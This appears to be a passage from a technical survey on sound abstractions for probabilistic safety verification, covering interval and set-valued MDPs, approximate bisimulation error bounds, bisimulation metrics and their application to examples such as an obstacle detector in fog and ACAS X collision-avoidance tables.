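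The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues states only that the average's value can be too high or too low. For intervals and games, it guarantees that the true value of every concrete state lies between the worst-case and best-case values of its abstract state. Nature or the opponent works against the controller in the worst case and helps it in the best case. Schmidt and colleagues prove this guarantee for intervals and rely on a 2010 proof by Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues for games.

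For intervals, induction on the number of steps left proves that $V_k(x)\le W_k(s)$ for every $x$ in $s$. As before, $V_k(x)$ is the true probability of reaching the unsafe set $U$ within $k$ steps under a fixed policy, and $W_k(s)$ is the worst-case value from robust value iteration.

With no steps left, both values are 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others. Now suppose that the claim holds for $k$ steps. Then, with $\mathcal P(s)$ for the set of distributions that the intervals allow at $s$,

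$$V_{k+1}(x)=\sum_{x'}P(x,x')\,V_k(x')\ \le\ \sum_{s'}p(x,s')\,W_k(s')\ \le\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s)}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,W_k(s')=W_{k+1}(s).$$

The first inequality replaces the value of each concrete successor with the worst-case value of its abstract state, which is at least as large by assumption. The second holds because the intervals allow the distribution of $x$, so the maximum can't be smaller than the value under that distribution. The same argument with a minimum gives the best case. If the controller also chooses actions, a minimum over actions appears on both sides and preserves the inequality.

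The induction doesn't depend on how the run reached $x$, so the abstract states don't have to be Markovian. The next step's probabilities lie inside the intervals whichever concrete state the run is in, and however its history has changed the chances of being there. With the average, the second inequality fails because the only allowed distribution is the average itself, which may not be the distribution of any merged state.

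Schmidt and colleagues tested all three constructions on standard verification benchmarks, mostly grid worlds and communication protocols. The smallest versions have about 1,000 to 47,000 states. They grouped states by looking for conditions on the state variables that guarantee a high or a low value, such as having a charged battery next to a charging station. One version of this procedure kept less than 20% of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks.

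All the interval and game bounds contained the true value, as they should. But on about half of the benchmarks, the interval MDP gave only the trivial range from 0 to 1. The games gave tighter ranges in about two thirds of the experiments and often gave the exact value. Policies computed from the average model did reasonably well in about 35 of 44 cases and were close to optimal in almost half, but a few were badly wrong. The average model is therefore often good enough for finding a policy but not for certifying it.

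These numbers are weak evidence of how the method performs on large systems, because it must solve the full model before it can find the groups. Some of the grouping computations on larger models did not finish within 12 hours. Schmidt and colleagues also tried reusing conditions found on small models for larger ones. The resulting abstractions were less than 20% of the original size, but some of the policies they produced were as bad as the worst possible one.

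### Sound intervals and learned intervals

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives a general definition of soundness. For each abstract state $s$ and action $a$, the abstract model has a set of allowed distributions over the next abstract state. The model is sound if this set always contains the true distribution from every concrete state $x$ in $s$ under $a$. Unsafe states must lead only back to themselves.

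An interval learned from pooled counts doesn't meet this definition, because it surrounds the average of the merged states' probabilities. In the detector example, the miss probability is 0.02 in clear weather and 0.5 in fog. The learned interval, from 0.0631 to 0.0731, contains neither value, so it is unsound for every merged state.

The sound interval is [0.02, 0.5]. Robust value iteration picks 0.5 at every frame, and the bound on five misses in a row is

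$$0.5^5=0.03125.$$

The true collision probability is 0.0031, so the bound is valid but ten times too high. The bound from the learned interval was about 1,500 times too low.

The factor of ten arises because the bound has to cover a run that starts in fog, and such a run collides with probability exactly 0.03125. The bound doesn't assume that only 10% of runs are foggy, so it stays valid even if every run next month is foggy. A tighter bound would depend on the share of foggy runs, which the analyst would have to estimate and which could change.

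| | Learned interval | Sound interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for the probability of a miss | 0.0631 to 0.0731 | 0.02 to 0.5 |
| What it contains | The average over the logged frames | The miss probability of every concrete state |
| Effect of more data | Narrower | None |
| Effect of recording the weather in the state | One interval for each kind of weather | The single values 0.02 and 0.5 |
| Bound on five misses | 0.0000021 | 0.031 |
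| True value with 10% foggy runs | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |

Both models are interval MDPs, and PRISM solves them with the same algorithm. The model checker's input file lists a lower and an upper end for each transition, but doesn't record whether they came from a confidence interval or from a minimum and maximum over concrete states. An analyst can therefore mistakenly describe the learned model as if it were the sound one. The claim that the bound "holds for all transition probabilities in the intervals" is true of both models, but the learned model's interval doesn't contain the probability for fog.

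The analyst can't tell from the pooled counts that the miss rate depends on the weather, so they need other information to get the interval [0.02, 0.5], such as a physical model of the camera or separate measurements in fog.

A sound interval can also be too wide to be useful as a bound. For the 1,000 merged states with one burst brake line, the sound interval for the collision probability is [0, 1]. The analyst can still tell from this width that the group contains states with opposite behaviour and needs splitting. The learned interval around 0.001 would look precise and give no sign of this.

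### Choosing the probabilities once or at every step

Robust value iteration takes a new maximum at every update, so the adversary may pick different transition probabilities each time the run returns to the same abstract state. Gracia and Lahijanian make this explicit by defining the adversary as a function of the state, the action and the time step.

Letting a transition probability vary within its interval from visit to visit is unnecessary if the states are truly Markovian and the interval only reflects limited data, because one true probability in the interval then applies for the whole run. It is essential if the interval covers several concrete states, because the concrete state behind an abstract state can change between visits.

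The machine with a hidden fault, from the section on transition counts, shows what can go wrong without it. Repairs always fail if the fault is present and always succeed if it is absent, so the sound interval for the success probability is [0, 1]. Suppose a technician opens the machine after one failed repair. The dangerous event is then a failed repair followed immediately by a successful one, which starts the machine while the technician is working on it.

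If the machine starts with a fault, the first repair fails for certain. The fault then clears with probability 0.4, in which case the second repair succeeds, so the true probability of the event is 0.4. If nature had to fix a single success probability $q$ for the whole run, the event would have probability $(1-q)\,q$, which is never more than 0.25, so the resulting bound would be invalid. With a new choice at every visit, nature can set the success probability to 0 and then to 1, which gives a valid but uninformative bound of 1.

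Fixing the probabilities is justified if the hidden variable cannot change during a run. If the failures came from a worn part instead, each machine would have its own constant success probability $q$, and 0.25 would be a correct bound on the same event. An analyst who knows that a hidden variable is constant can therefore get a much tighter bound by fixing the probabilities, but has to search over the whole model at once because robust value iteration no longer applies.

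For five misses in a row, the distinction makes no difference, since the worst choice is the same at every frame.

Schmidt and colleagues define an interval MDP as the set of all ordinary MDPs whose probabilities lie in the intervals, which seems to mean that nature fixes the probabilities once rather than choosing them anew at each step. Their theorem is about reaching a target with no step limit. For such properties, both readings give the same worst case as long as nature chooses separately for each abstract state and action, because the worst choice in a state is the same on every visit. With a step limit, the worst choice may depend on how many steps are left, so a bound for a limited horizon should let nature choose anew at each step, as the induction does.

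Neither reading rescues the learned interval. Nature can change its mind at every frame, but the highest miss probability it can pick is 0.0731.

### Intervals from known dynamics

When the equations of motion are known, an analyst can compute sound intervals without any data. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) does this for controllers that choose actions at random, with probabilities set by a neural network. The physical environment in the model is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the controller.

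In Bacci and Parker's method, an abstract state is a flat-sided region of positions and speeds. The network can give quite different action probabilities at two points in the same region, so they calculate the range of each action's probability over the region. They encode the network as an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables, and solve it for the smallest and largest raw scores the network can give each action. From these scores they derive lower and upper limits on the action's probability. Because the optimisation covers every point in the region, the limits also hold at points no one has tested.

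If the range for some action is too wide, the program splits the region in two and repeats the calculation. It counts a region as unsafe if any point in it is unsafe, so the regions don't have to line up exactly with the unsafe set. The resulting interval MDP gives an upper bound on the probability that the controller reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps.

Bacci and Parker prove this by the same kind of induction. In their printed proof, nature takes the upper end of every interval at once, although these ends can add up to more than 1. The theorem still holds, because the network's actual probabilities at any point in the region lie inside the intervals and add up to 1. Bacci and Parker also note that the smallest value nature can force is not necessarily a lower bound on the true failure probability, so the method can certify a controller as safe but can't prove it unsafe.

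A valid bound can be far from the true probability. In one of their tests, a controller has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps from a wide range of starting heights and speeds. The upper bound on the probability of failure was 0.63 with rectangular regions and 0 with eight-sided regions. Both bounds are valid, so the true probability is 0.

In a second test, a car had to keep its distance from the car in front for seven steps. For the same network, the bound ranged from 0.031 to 0.62 depending on the shape of the regions, how finely the program split them, and whether it saved time by reusing larger regions it had already explored. The tightest bound took about two and a half hours to compute. For an inverted pendulum with three possible actions, the bound was 0.057 over six steps.

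These horizons are typically the longest that the method could handle within three hours, and the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. Bacci and Parker also assume that the controller sees its true position and speed. The abstraction is sound only relative to the concrete model, so its intervals cover all the differences between merged states but not the effects of variables that the concrete model omits, such as weather.

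### Behaviour that intervals allow and the system lacks

Gracia and Lahijanian consider systems whose next state is a known function of the current state, the control input and a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind, with a known distribution. They divide the disturbances into cells and compute the set of states the system can reach from a given region under the disturbances in each cell. The upper end of a transition's probability interval is the total probability of the cells whose reachable set touches the target region. The lower end counts only the cells whose reachable set lies entirely inside it.

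Their example has five cells, each with probability 0.2, and six regions in a row. The first cell can lead to region 1 or 2, the second to region 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which can lead to region 5 or 6. No cell's reachable set lies within a single region, so the lower bound on each region's probability is 0. The upper bound is 0.2 for regions 1 and 6 and 0.4 for the other four.

Under these intervals, nature can put probability 0.2 on region 1, 0.4 on region 2, 0.4 on region 3 and none on the rest. The real system can't do this, since the fifth cell always takes it to region 5 or 6. The model remains sound because extra behaviour can only raise the worst case, but the bound gets looser.

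Gracia and Lahijanian avoid the problem with a set-valued MDP. Each cell of disturbances leads, with its known probability, to the set of regions that it can reach, and nature then chooses a region from that set. The update for a worst-case risk becomes

$$W_{k+1}(s)=\sum_{c}P(c)\,\max_{s'\in q(s,c)}W_k(s'),$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of the cell $c$ and $q(s,c)$ is the set of regions that the system can reach from $s$ when the disturbance lies in $c$.

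Suppose the worst-case risks of regions 1 to 6 are 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. The interval MDP gives $0.2\times1+0.4\times0.6+0.4\times0.2=0.52$. The set-valued MDP uses the larger risk in each pair and gives $0.2\times(1+0.6+0.2+0+0)=0.36$. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the set-valued model is never looser than an interval model built from the same regions and cells, even if the interval model also bounds the probabilities of larger groups of regions.

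They compared the models on three control problems. In one, which required keeping the temperatures of four rooms within limits, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds on the probability of success was 0.150 for the interval MDP and 0.021 for the set-valued MDP. The difference was even greater for a simulated vehicle with three state variables, about 27,000 regions and a coarse division of the disturbances. The interval MDP certified an average success probability of only 0.048, although its controller succeeded in 87% of simulated runs. The set-valued MDP certified 0.411, and its controller succeeded in 91%.

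Finding a controller took longer with the set-valued model in both problems. For the four rooms, it took 6.8 minutes, compared with 1.1. Interval models with extra bounds on groups of regions were much slower, and they reached the six-hour time limit on finer divisions of the vehicle's disturbances.

### Whether smaller regions make the bound exact

*On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) shows that whether a sound abstraction approaches the true probability as its regions shrink depends on how the abstraction is constructed. The paper measures the ambiguity of an abstract state by the largest distance between two distributions that its model allows, using a distance that accounts for how far apart the regions are. If this ambiguity shrinks to zero everywhere as the regions shrink, the lower and upper bounds both converge to the best achievable probability.

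Set-valued MDPs meet this condition when the dynamics are known and smooth, the safe region is bounded, and the disturbance is bounded and has no single outcome with positive probability. A program that keeps splitting regions will therefore reach any desired precision in finite time. Interval MDPs built from reachable sets have no such guarantee.

The row of regions shows why. Suppose there are 100 cells with probability 0.01 each, and each can lead to either of two neighbouring regions out of 101. The lower ends of the intervals are still 0, and the upper ends are 0.02 for all regions except the first and the last. Nature can then put probability 0.99 on the first 50 regions, although their true probability is at most 0.5. Using smaller cells and regions does not help, because each reachable set still overlaps two regions and the upper ends stay about twice as large as they should be. In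 the set-valued model, nature can move the outcome of each cell by at most one region, so the highest probability for the first 50 regions is 0.5.

Gracia and Lahijanian limit the negative result to intervals from reachable sets. Earlier methods for systems with simple dynamics and noise, such as linear systems with Gaussian noise, calculate the exact smallest and largest probability for each region, and their interval models converge. The condition is also only sufficient, so another construction could converge without meeting it.

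### Collision-avoidance tables for aircraft

Practical systems don't always use sound abstractions. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to prevent mid-air collisions, advises pilots to climb, descend or avoid certain manoeuvres. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP over a grid of relative altitudes, vertical speeds and times to closest approach. They solved it in advance and stored the resulting costs in tables, which the system interpolates in flight.

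Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the tables against a separate model in which the aircraft move continuously. They used a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion and discrete decisions to work out, for each type of advice, the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it avoids a collision. They compared these safe regions with the advice in the version of ACAS X then under development and found cases where the advice conflicted with their safety theorem.

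The MDP behind the tables could not have ruled out such cases. Its solution minimises an expected cost that balances collision risk against unnecessary alerts, averaged over random movements of the aircraft. An encounter that ends badly can have a low expected cost if the model assigns that outcome a low probability. The calculation also uses grid points and interpolates between them, whereas a sound abstraction would have to cover every position in each grid cell.

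The theorem makes its own assumptions, for example about how quickly pilots respond and how the other aircraft flies. Advice that conflicts with the theorem is not guaranteed to be safe under those assumptions, but the conflict does not show how often a collision would follow.

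## Approximate bisimulation and how its error grows with the horizon

A sound abstraction widens its transition probabilities until they cover every merged concrete state. Alternatively, an analyst can keep a single probability for each transition, solve the merged model, and add a correction to the result for the differences between merged states. Approximate bisimulation provides this correction, and its size depends on how much the merged states differ in one step and how many steps the bound covers.

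### Exact bisimulation and small errors

If the merged states are exactly bisimilar, the correction is zero. Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas of PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), which is used to write requirements such as "the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps is at most 0.01". *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) cites this result for PCTL*, a larger logic that contains PCTL. Model checkers such as Storm use it to merge bisimilar states before checking, which gives the same answers from a smaller model.

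Estimated probabilities almost never meet the condition. Suppose two concrete states both lead to a miss with probability 0.068, and the analyst observes each 10,000 times. The chance that the two counts of misses are equal is only about 1%. If the counts differ at all, the states are not bisimilar in the estimated model, and a program that merges only bisimilar states will keep them separate.

The opposite error, in which states are bisimilar in the estimated model but not in reality, is more dangerous. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. The chain never leaves the first state. From the second, it has probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of moving to a state with a different label, which could be a collision, and otherwise stays put. If $\varepsilon=0$, the two states are bisimilar. If $\varepsilon$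 is one in a million, the second state eventually leads to a collision with probability 1, but 10,000 observations would most likely give an estimate of 0 for $\varepsilon$.

Fatmi and colleagues measure such differences with the bisimilarity distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The distance between two states is the largest difference in their values for any formula of an expressive logic that covers reachability and safety. It is 0 exactly when the states are bisimilar. In the example, it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as $\varepsilon$ is positive. In another example, someone tosses a coin until it lands on tails. The distance between a fair coin and one with a bias of $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon/(0.5+\varepsilon)$, so here a small error in the probabilities has a small effect.

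The coins are harmless because both runs end in the same state, "tails". Fatmi and colleagues generalize this by calling two states robustly bisimilar if one can run them side by side, matching their steps, so that both runs reach the same state with probability 1. They prove that the distance between such states stays small under any small enough change in the transition probabilities. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, prove the converse, that the distance between bisimilar states can jump whenever they are not robustly bisimilar. They also give an example of two states that are close but not bisimilar, whose distance jumps from 0.05 to 1. An analyst who accepts errors of 0.1 might treat those two states as interchangeable, and an arbitrarily small error in the estimated transition probabilities would make that wrong.

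The 2025 paper tested robust merging in PRISM on 160 models from 13 families. In four families, robust merging left a larger model than ordinary bisimulation merging. For one property of a file-transfer protocol with 1,349 states, ordinary merging leaves 10 states and robust merging leaves 711. For an anonymity protocol with 111,294 states, ordinary merging leaves 81 states in 0.2 seconds, and robust merging leaves 38,770 in 49 minutes. The smaller models are correct if the probabilities are exactly as written, but this is not assured when the probabilities are estimated.

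These jumps concern what happens over an unlimited number of steps. Over a fixed number of steps, small errors in the transition probabilities have small effects, which the analyst can bound.

### From one step to N steps

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of outcomes. Let $\hat P(s,s')$ be the transition probability in the merged model and $p(x,s')$ the probability that the concrete state $x$ moves to some member of $s'$. The one-step error is the largest total-variation distance between an abstract state's transition distribution and that of any concrete state merged in it:

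$$\varepsilon=\max_{s}\ \max_{x\in s}\ \frac12\sum_{s'}\big|\hat P(s,s')-p(x,s')\big|.$$

In an MDP, the maximum also runs over actions. If $\varepsilon=0$ and merged states have the same label, the partition is an exact bisimulation.

Let $E$ be any event that depends only on which abstract states a run visits in its first $N$ steps, such as reaching an unsafe state. Then for every concrete state $x$ in $s$,

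$$\big|\Pr_x(E)-\Pr_s(E)\big|\ \le\ 1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\ \le\ N\varepsilon.$$

The proof uses a coupling, which means running the real system and the merged model together with shared randomness. The system starts in $x$ and the model in $s$. Suppose that after some number of steps the system is in a concrete state $y$ and the model is in the abstract state $t$ that contains $y$. The two distributions over the next abstract state have an overlap of

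$$\sum_{s'}\min\big\{\hat P(t,s'),\,p(y,s')\big\}\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon,$$

because the overlap is 1 minus the total-variation distance. In fog, for example, the detector misses with probability 0.5 and the model with probability 0.068. The overlap is $0.068+0.5=0.568$, where 0.068 is the shared chance of a miss and 0.5 the shared chance of a detection.

With probability equal to the overlap, the coupling draws one next abstract state for both runs. Otherwise, it draws a separate state for each run from that run's remaining probability, and their abstract states differ. When the system's next abstract state is $s'$, the coupling picks a concrete state within $s'$ using the system's probabilities. Each run on its own then has the correct distribution.

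At every step, runs that are still together stay together with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This holds for every concrete state, so the abstract states need not be Markovian, as with sound intervals. After $N$ steps, the runs are still together with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. In that case they have visited the same abstract states, so $E$ happened in both or in neither. The probabilities of $E$ therefore differ by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With actions, the same proof works if the controller's choices depend only on the abstract states.

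Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a bound of this form, including for systems with a continuous range of states. They also show that it can't be improved in general. The two states from the collision example attain it, since one never collides and the other collides within $N$ steps with probability exactly $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Bian and Abate also interpret the bound as a limit on how well an observer can guess whether a run came from the system or the model. If a fair coin decides which one the observer sees and the bound is 0.095, the observer can guess correctly at most 54.8% of the time.

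### How small the one-step error has to be

A one-step error of 0.001 sounds small, but the correction grows almost in proportion to the number of steps until it approaches 1.

| Number of steps | Correction if $\varepsilon=0.001$ | $\varepsilon$ needed for a correction of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | $2\times10^{-7}$ |
| 100 | 0.095 | $10^{-8}$ |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | $10^{-9}$ |
| 36,000 (an hour at ten steps a second) | almost exactly 1 | $2.8\times10^{-11}$ |

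For the detector, $\varepsilon$ is the abstraction error in fog, 0.432, and the five-step correction is $1-0.568^5\approx0.94$. Adding this to the certified collision probability of 2.1 in a million gives an upper bound of about 94%, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

The correction can be smaller when runs tend to end early. Spork and colleagues quote a result by Haesaert and colleagues for the probability of ever reaching a goal, with no time limit. The difference between two states with one-step error $\varepsilon$ is at most

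$$\varepsilon\cdot\mathbb E(T),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps until the run reaches the goal or a state from which the goal is out of reach. States that can no longer reach the goal need a label of their own. Without that condition, the bound fails badly. Spork and colleagues show three states that are pairwise within any chosen $\varepsilon>0$ of one another, but reach the goal with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1. With it, the bound can't be improved in general.

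The detector model meets the condition because "stopped" is a separate state. Most runs end at the first frame, and the expected number of steps is 1.07, so the correction falls from 0.94 to about 0.46. That is still far too large for a safety claim, but the improvement could be considerable in a long-running system where most runs finish quickly.

### Choosing a better abstract distribution

The analyst can reduce $\varepsilon$ without changing the partition by choosing different transition probabilities for the merged model. In the detector model, a miss probability of 0.26, halfway between 0.02 and 0.5, gives $\varepsilon=0.24$ instead of 0.432. The five-step correction is then 0.75. No other miss probability gives a smaller $\varepsilon$, because every number is at least 0.24 away from either 0.02 or 0.5.

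Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues (2018) developed an early way to lower $\varepsilon$ in *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes*. The standard method represents each group by one of its concrete states, but they allow any distribution, even one that belongs to no concrete state. This can cut the error to half the largest gap between two merged states, but no further.

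Their example has 11 states in three groups. In one group, the concrete probabilities of moving to the third group are 0.29, 0.35, 0.36 and 0.39. The best concrete representative, with 0.35, has an error of 0.06, while a probability of 0.34 has an error of 0.05. This lowers the overall error from 0.06 to 0.05, and the correction over 20 steps, the longest horizon tested, from 0.71 to 0.64. Sometimes no distribution has an error as low as half the gap between the states' probabilities, because probabilities have to add up to 1. In one such case, half the gap is 0.03, the best concrete representative has an error of 0.05, and the method gets the error down to 0.033.

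The paper measures the error as the largest difference in the probability of moving to any single group. This equals the total-variation distance for up to three groups but can underestimate it for four or more. For example, if a concrete state moves to four groups with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the model uses 0.25 for each, the probability for each group differs by 0.05. But the probability of moving to one of the first two groups differs by 0.1. With more than three groups, the formula for $N$ steps should therefore use the total-variation distance.

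Often several distributions have the same smallest error, and Zacchia Lun and colleagues keep all of them as an interval MDP. These intervals are not sound in the sense of the previous section. For example, the probability of moving to the third group is fixed at 0.34, although the concrete values run from 0.29 to 0.39. The model checker's result is therefore valid only with the correction added. The set-valued models that Gracia and Lahijanian published in 2025 include every concrete behaviour, so they need no correction.

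### Tolerances that add up

The definition of $\varepsilon$ used here compares each concrete state with its abstract state. If states were instead merged whenever they were close to each other, small differences could add up along a chain. Suppose the detector's miss probability rises with fog density from 0.02 to 0.5 in steps of 0.001. Neighbouring densities have miss probabilities within 0.001 of each other, so merging neighbours puts every density in one group. An analyst who then used $\varepsilon=0.001$ would calculate a five-frame correction of 0.005, but the collision probabilities at the two ends of the chain differ by 0.031.

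The $\varepsilon$-bisimulation defined by Desharnais and colleagues avoids this. Two related states have the same label, and each can match any move of the other by moving to related states, with a shortfall in probability of at most $\varepsilon$. Tolerances add along a chain of states, so two densities that are two steps apart are related with tolerance 0.002, and the densities at the two ends only with tolerance 0.48. However, the relation doesn't divide the states into groups, so it doesn't directly give a merged model.

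Spork and colleagues compare this definition with several others. A looser one compares only the probabilities of moving to sets of states that are closed under the relation. If one state always leads to clear weather and another always leads to dense fog, both lead with probability 1 to the chain of densities, so the looser definition treats them as equivalent. Such states can have opposite outcomes after two steps, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The coupling proof fails for the looser definition because the matched states need not behave alike afterwards.

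Other definitions require the relation to divide the states into groups, so that an analyst can merge the states in each group. Spork and colleagues introduce one such definition, $\varepsilon$-perturbed bisimulation, which allows a grouping if changing each state's transition probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$ in total would make the grouping an exact bisimulation. Any partition with a one-step error of $\varepsilon$, as defined above, satisfies this definition with tolerance $2\varepsilon$, because shifting a probability of $\varepsilon$ from one group to another lowers one group's probability by $\varepsilon$ and raises the other's by $\varepsilon$.

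Spork and colleagues based their definition on work by Kiefer and Tang, who start from a chain with slightly wrong probabilities and try to construct the merged model of the unknown correct chain. An analyst with estimated probabilities is in a similar position. But Spork and colleagues find that under definitions of this kind, there may be no single coarsest grouping, and two chains that are exactly bisimilar may not be interchangeable. Deciding whether two chains are related is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method for large models. But calculating $\varepsilon$ for a partition already chosen is easy if the concrete probabilities are known.

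### Rare events and multiplicative errors

All these definitions measure absolute differences between probabilities, so they work poorly for rare accidents. A correction of 0.001 hardly matters for a success probability of 0.95, but it is a thousand times larger than a collision probability of one in a million. The one-step error also includes differences that don't affect safety. Suppose two merged states differ by 0.01 in the probability that the car drifts slightly left rather than right, and the direction has no effect on the chance of a collision. The correction over 100 steps is still 0.63.

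A multiplicative error limits the ratio between probabilities. Suppose that every concrete state $x$ in $s$ satisfies

$$p(x,s')\le(1+\delta)\,\hat P(s,s')\quad\text{for every } s'.$$

Every path of $N$ steps is then at most $(1+\delta)^N$ times as likely in the real system as in the model. The same holds for the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $N$ steps:

$$V_N(x)\le(1+\delta)^N\,\hat V_N(s).$$

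With $\delta=0.001$ and $N=100$, a model probability of one in a million can rise to at most 1.105 in a million. For the detector, the largest ratio is $0.5/0.068\approx7.35$, and the bound is

$$7.35^5\times0.068^5\approx0.031,$$

which is the collision probability of a foggy run and the same as the bound from the sound interval. The correction based on total variation gave 0.94.

Multiplicative errors do better on rare events because the condition is much harder to meet. With $\delta=0.001$, the model must match a transition probability of $10^{-8}$ to within about $10^{-11}$. No value of $\delta$ is large enough if the model gives probability 0 to a transition that some concrete state can make, as models learned from data often do. In the group of 1,000 vehicles with one burst brake line, the ratio is 1,000 after one step. Even a moderate ratio per step gives a useless bound over a long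 horizon, since $1.1^{100}$ is about 13,800.

An analyst who knows $\delta$ can do better by setting each interval to $[0, \min(1, (1+\delta)\hat P(s,s'))]$. The resulting model is sound, and its worst-case probability never exceeds 1 or the multiplicative bound.

### Bisimulation metrics

A way to discount harmless differences is to measure how far apart two states are by the consequences of their next steps. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first published in 2004, do this for MDPs with rewards. They wanted a distance that is 0 exactly for bisimilar states and changes smoothly when the probabilities or rewards do. Let $r(x,a)$ be the reward for action $a$ in state $x$ and $\gamma<1$ the discount factor, which makes a reward $t$ steps ahead worth $\gamma^t$ times as much. The distance is the solution of

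$$d(x,y)=\max_a\Big(\big|r(x,a)-r(y,a)\big|+\gamma\,T_d\big(P(x,a,\cdot),P(y,a,\cdot)\big)\Big).$$

$T_d$ is the Kantorovich distance. It treats the two distributions as piles of sand and gives the lowest cost of turning one pile into the other, when moving a unit of sand from state $u$ to state $v$ costs $d(u,v)$. The distance appears on both sides of the equation, so a program starts with 0 for every pair and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. Ferns and colleagues use weights for the two terms that sum to at most 1, which keeps the distances between 0 and 1. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the scaling shown here, in which the value bound is simply

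$$|V^*(x)-V^*(y)|\le d(x,y),$$

where $V^*(x)$ is the best expected discounted reward from $x$.

The bound follows by induction on the number of steps left, and it is trivially true with none left. The optimal values of two states differ by at most the difference in their immediate rewards plus $\gamma$ times the difference in the expected value of the next state, maximized over actions. The Kantorovich distance limits the difference in the expected value of any function that changes by at most $d(u,v)$ between any two states $u$ and $v$. So if the bound holds with $k$ steps left, it also holds with $k+1$.

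Fatmi and colleagues use the version of bisimilarity distance meant for verification, which has labels instead of rewards and no discount. They express it as the smallest probability, over all ways of running the model side by side from two states, that the runs ever reach a pair of states with different labels. This refines the coupling proof, which counts an error as soon as the runs differ, by following them further and counting an error only if one reaches a collision when the other does not.

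For the detector, with only the labels "collision" and "no collision", consider the model's starting state and a foggy run. With probability 0.432, the foggy run misses in the first frame and the model detects the obstacle. The model is then safe, and the foggy run collides with probability $0.5^4=0.0625$. With probability 0.068, both miss, and the remaining distance is also about 0.0625. The total is

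$$0.432\times0.0625+0.068\times0.0625\approx0.031.$$

This is again the true risk in fog, since the risk in the model is negligible. The metric is additive, but it avoids most of the looseness of the one-step bound. It requires more knowledge, because the analyst needs the concrete transition probabilities, including those in fog. It also requires more computation, because the number of operations in the algorithm that Ferns and colleagues analyse grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of concrete states.

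Discounting makes their metric smooth. In the example with a small chance $\varepsilon$ of a collision at each step, suppose a collision costs 1. The expected discounted cost is $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$, which shrinks to 0 with $\varepsilon$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$ it is 0.09, although the probability of an eventual collision is 1. Discounting with this $\gamma$ has the same effect as ending the run with probability 0.01 after each step, so collisions after the first few hundred steps add little to the expected cost.

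*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) extends the value bounds to undiscounted total reward and to average reward per step, and derives error bounds for merging states. The total-reward case matters most for safety because the probability of an eventual collision is an undiscounted total reward. In this case, the equation for the optimal values can have several solutions. For example, at a state that always returns to itself and earns nothing, the equation reduces to $V(x)=V(x)$, which is true for any number. The paper's total-reward bound therefore applies to the actual optimal return, not to every solution of the equation.

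### The loss from planning with merged states

Learners often use a merged model to choose a policy, and a different bound limits how much worse that policy can be than the best one. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of their work on dependent samples, quote such a bound for approximate model-similarity abstractions. In these, any two merged states differ by at most $\eta$ in their reward for each action, and by at most $\eta$ in their probability of moving to each abstract state. If $\bar\pi^*$ is the optimal policy of the merged model and $|\bar S|$ the number of abstract states, then for every concrete state $x$

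$$V^*(x)-V^{\bar\pi^*}(x)\ \le\ \frac{2\eta+2\gamma\,(|\bar S|-1)\,\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The factor $|\bar S|-1$ appears because $\eta$ limits the difference in each transition probability separately, and these differences can add up over the possible successors. The denominator is squared because a discount factor $\gamma$ corresponds to a horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and an error at each step can send the system to a state whose value is wrong by as much as $1/(1-\gamma)$. In a safety calculation, the value of a state is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the correction grows only linearly with the number of steps.

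With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a policy's value is at most 100. For seven abstract states and $\eta=0.001$, the bound on the loss is 139, which exceeds the largest possible loss. With $\eta=10^{-6}$, the bound falls to 0.14 for seven abstract states, but for 1,008, the number of tiles for the valley car, it is about 20, a fifth of the largest possible value.

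## Joining abstraction guarantees to statistical ones

A confidence interval around pooled counts covers sampling error but not the differences between merged states. A sound abstraction covers those differences, but building one usually requires the concrete probabilities. If the analyst knows a system mainly through data, a valid safety bound has to allow for both sampling error and the differences between merged states.

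### What each guarantee covers

| | Abstraction guarantee | Statistical guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Holds for | Every concrete state merged in an abstract state | All but a share $\alpha$ of the data sets that the analyst might have collected |
| Needs | A concrete model, or some other limit on how much merged states differ | Samples from the system |
| Covers | Abstraction error | Sampling error |
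| Error that remains | Anything that the concrete model omits or gets wrong | The gap between the average over the merged states and each one of them |
| Effect of more data | None | Narrower intervals |
| Bound on five misses for the detector (true value 0.0031) | 0.031 | 0.0000021 |

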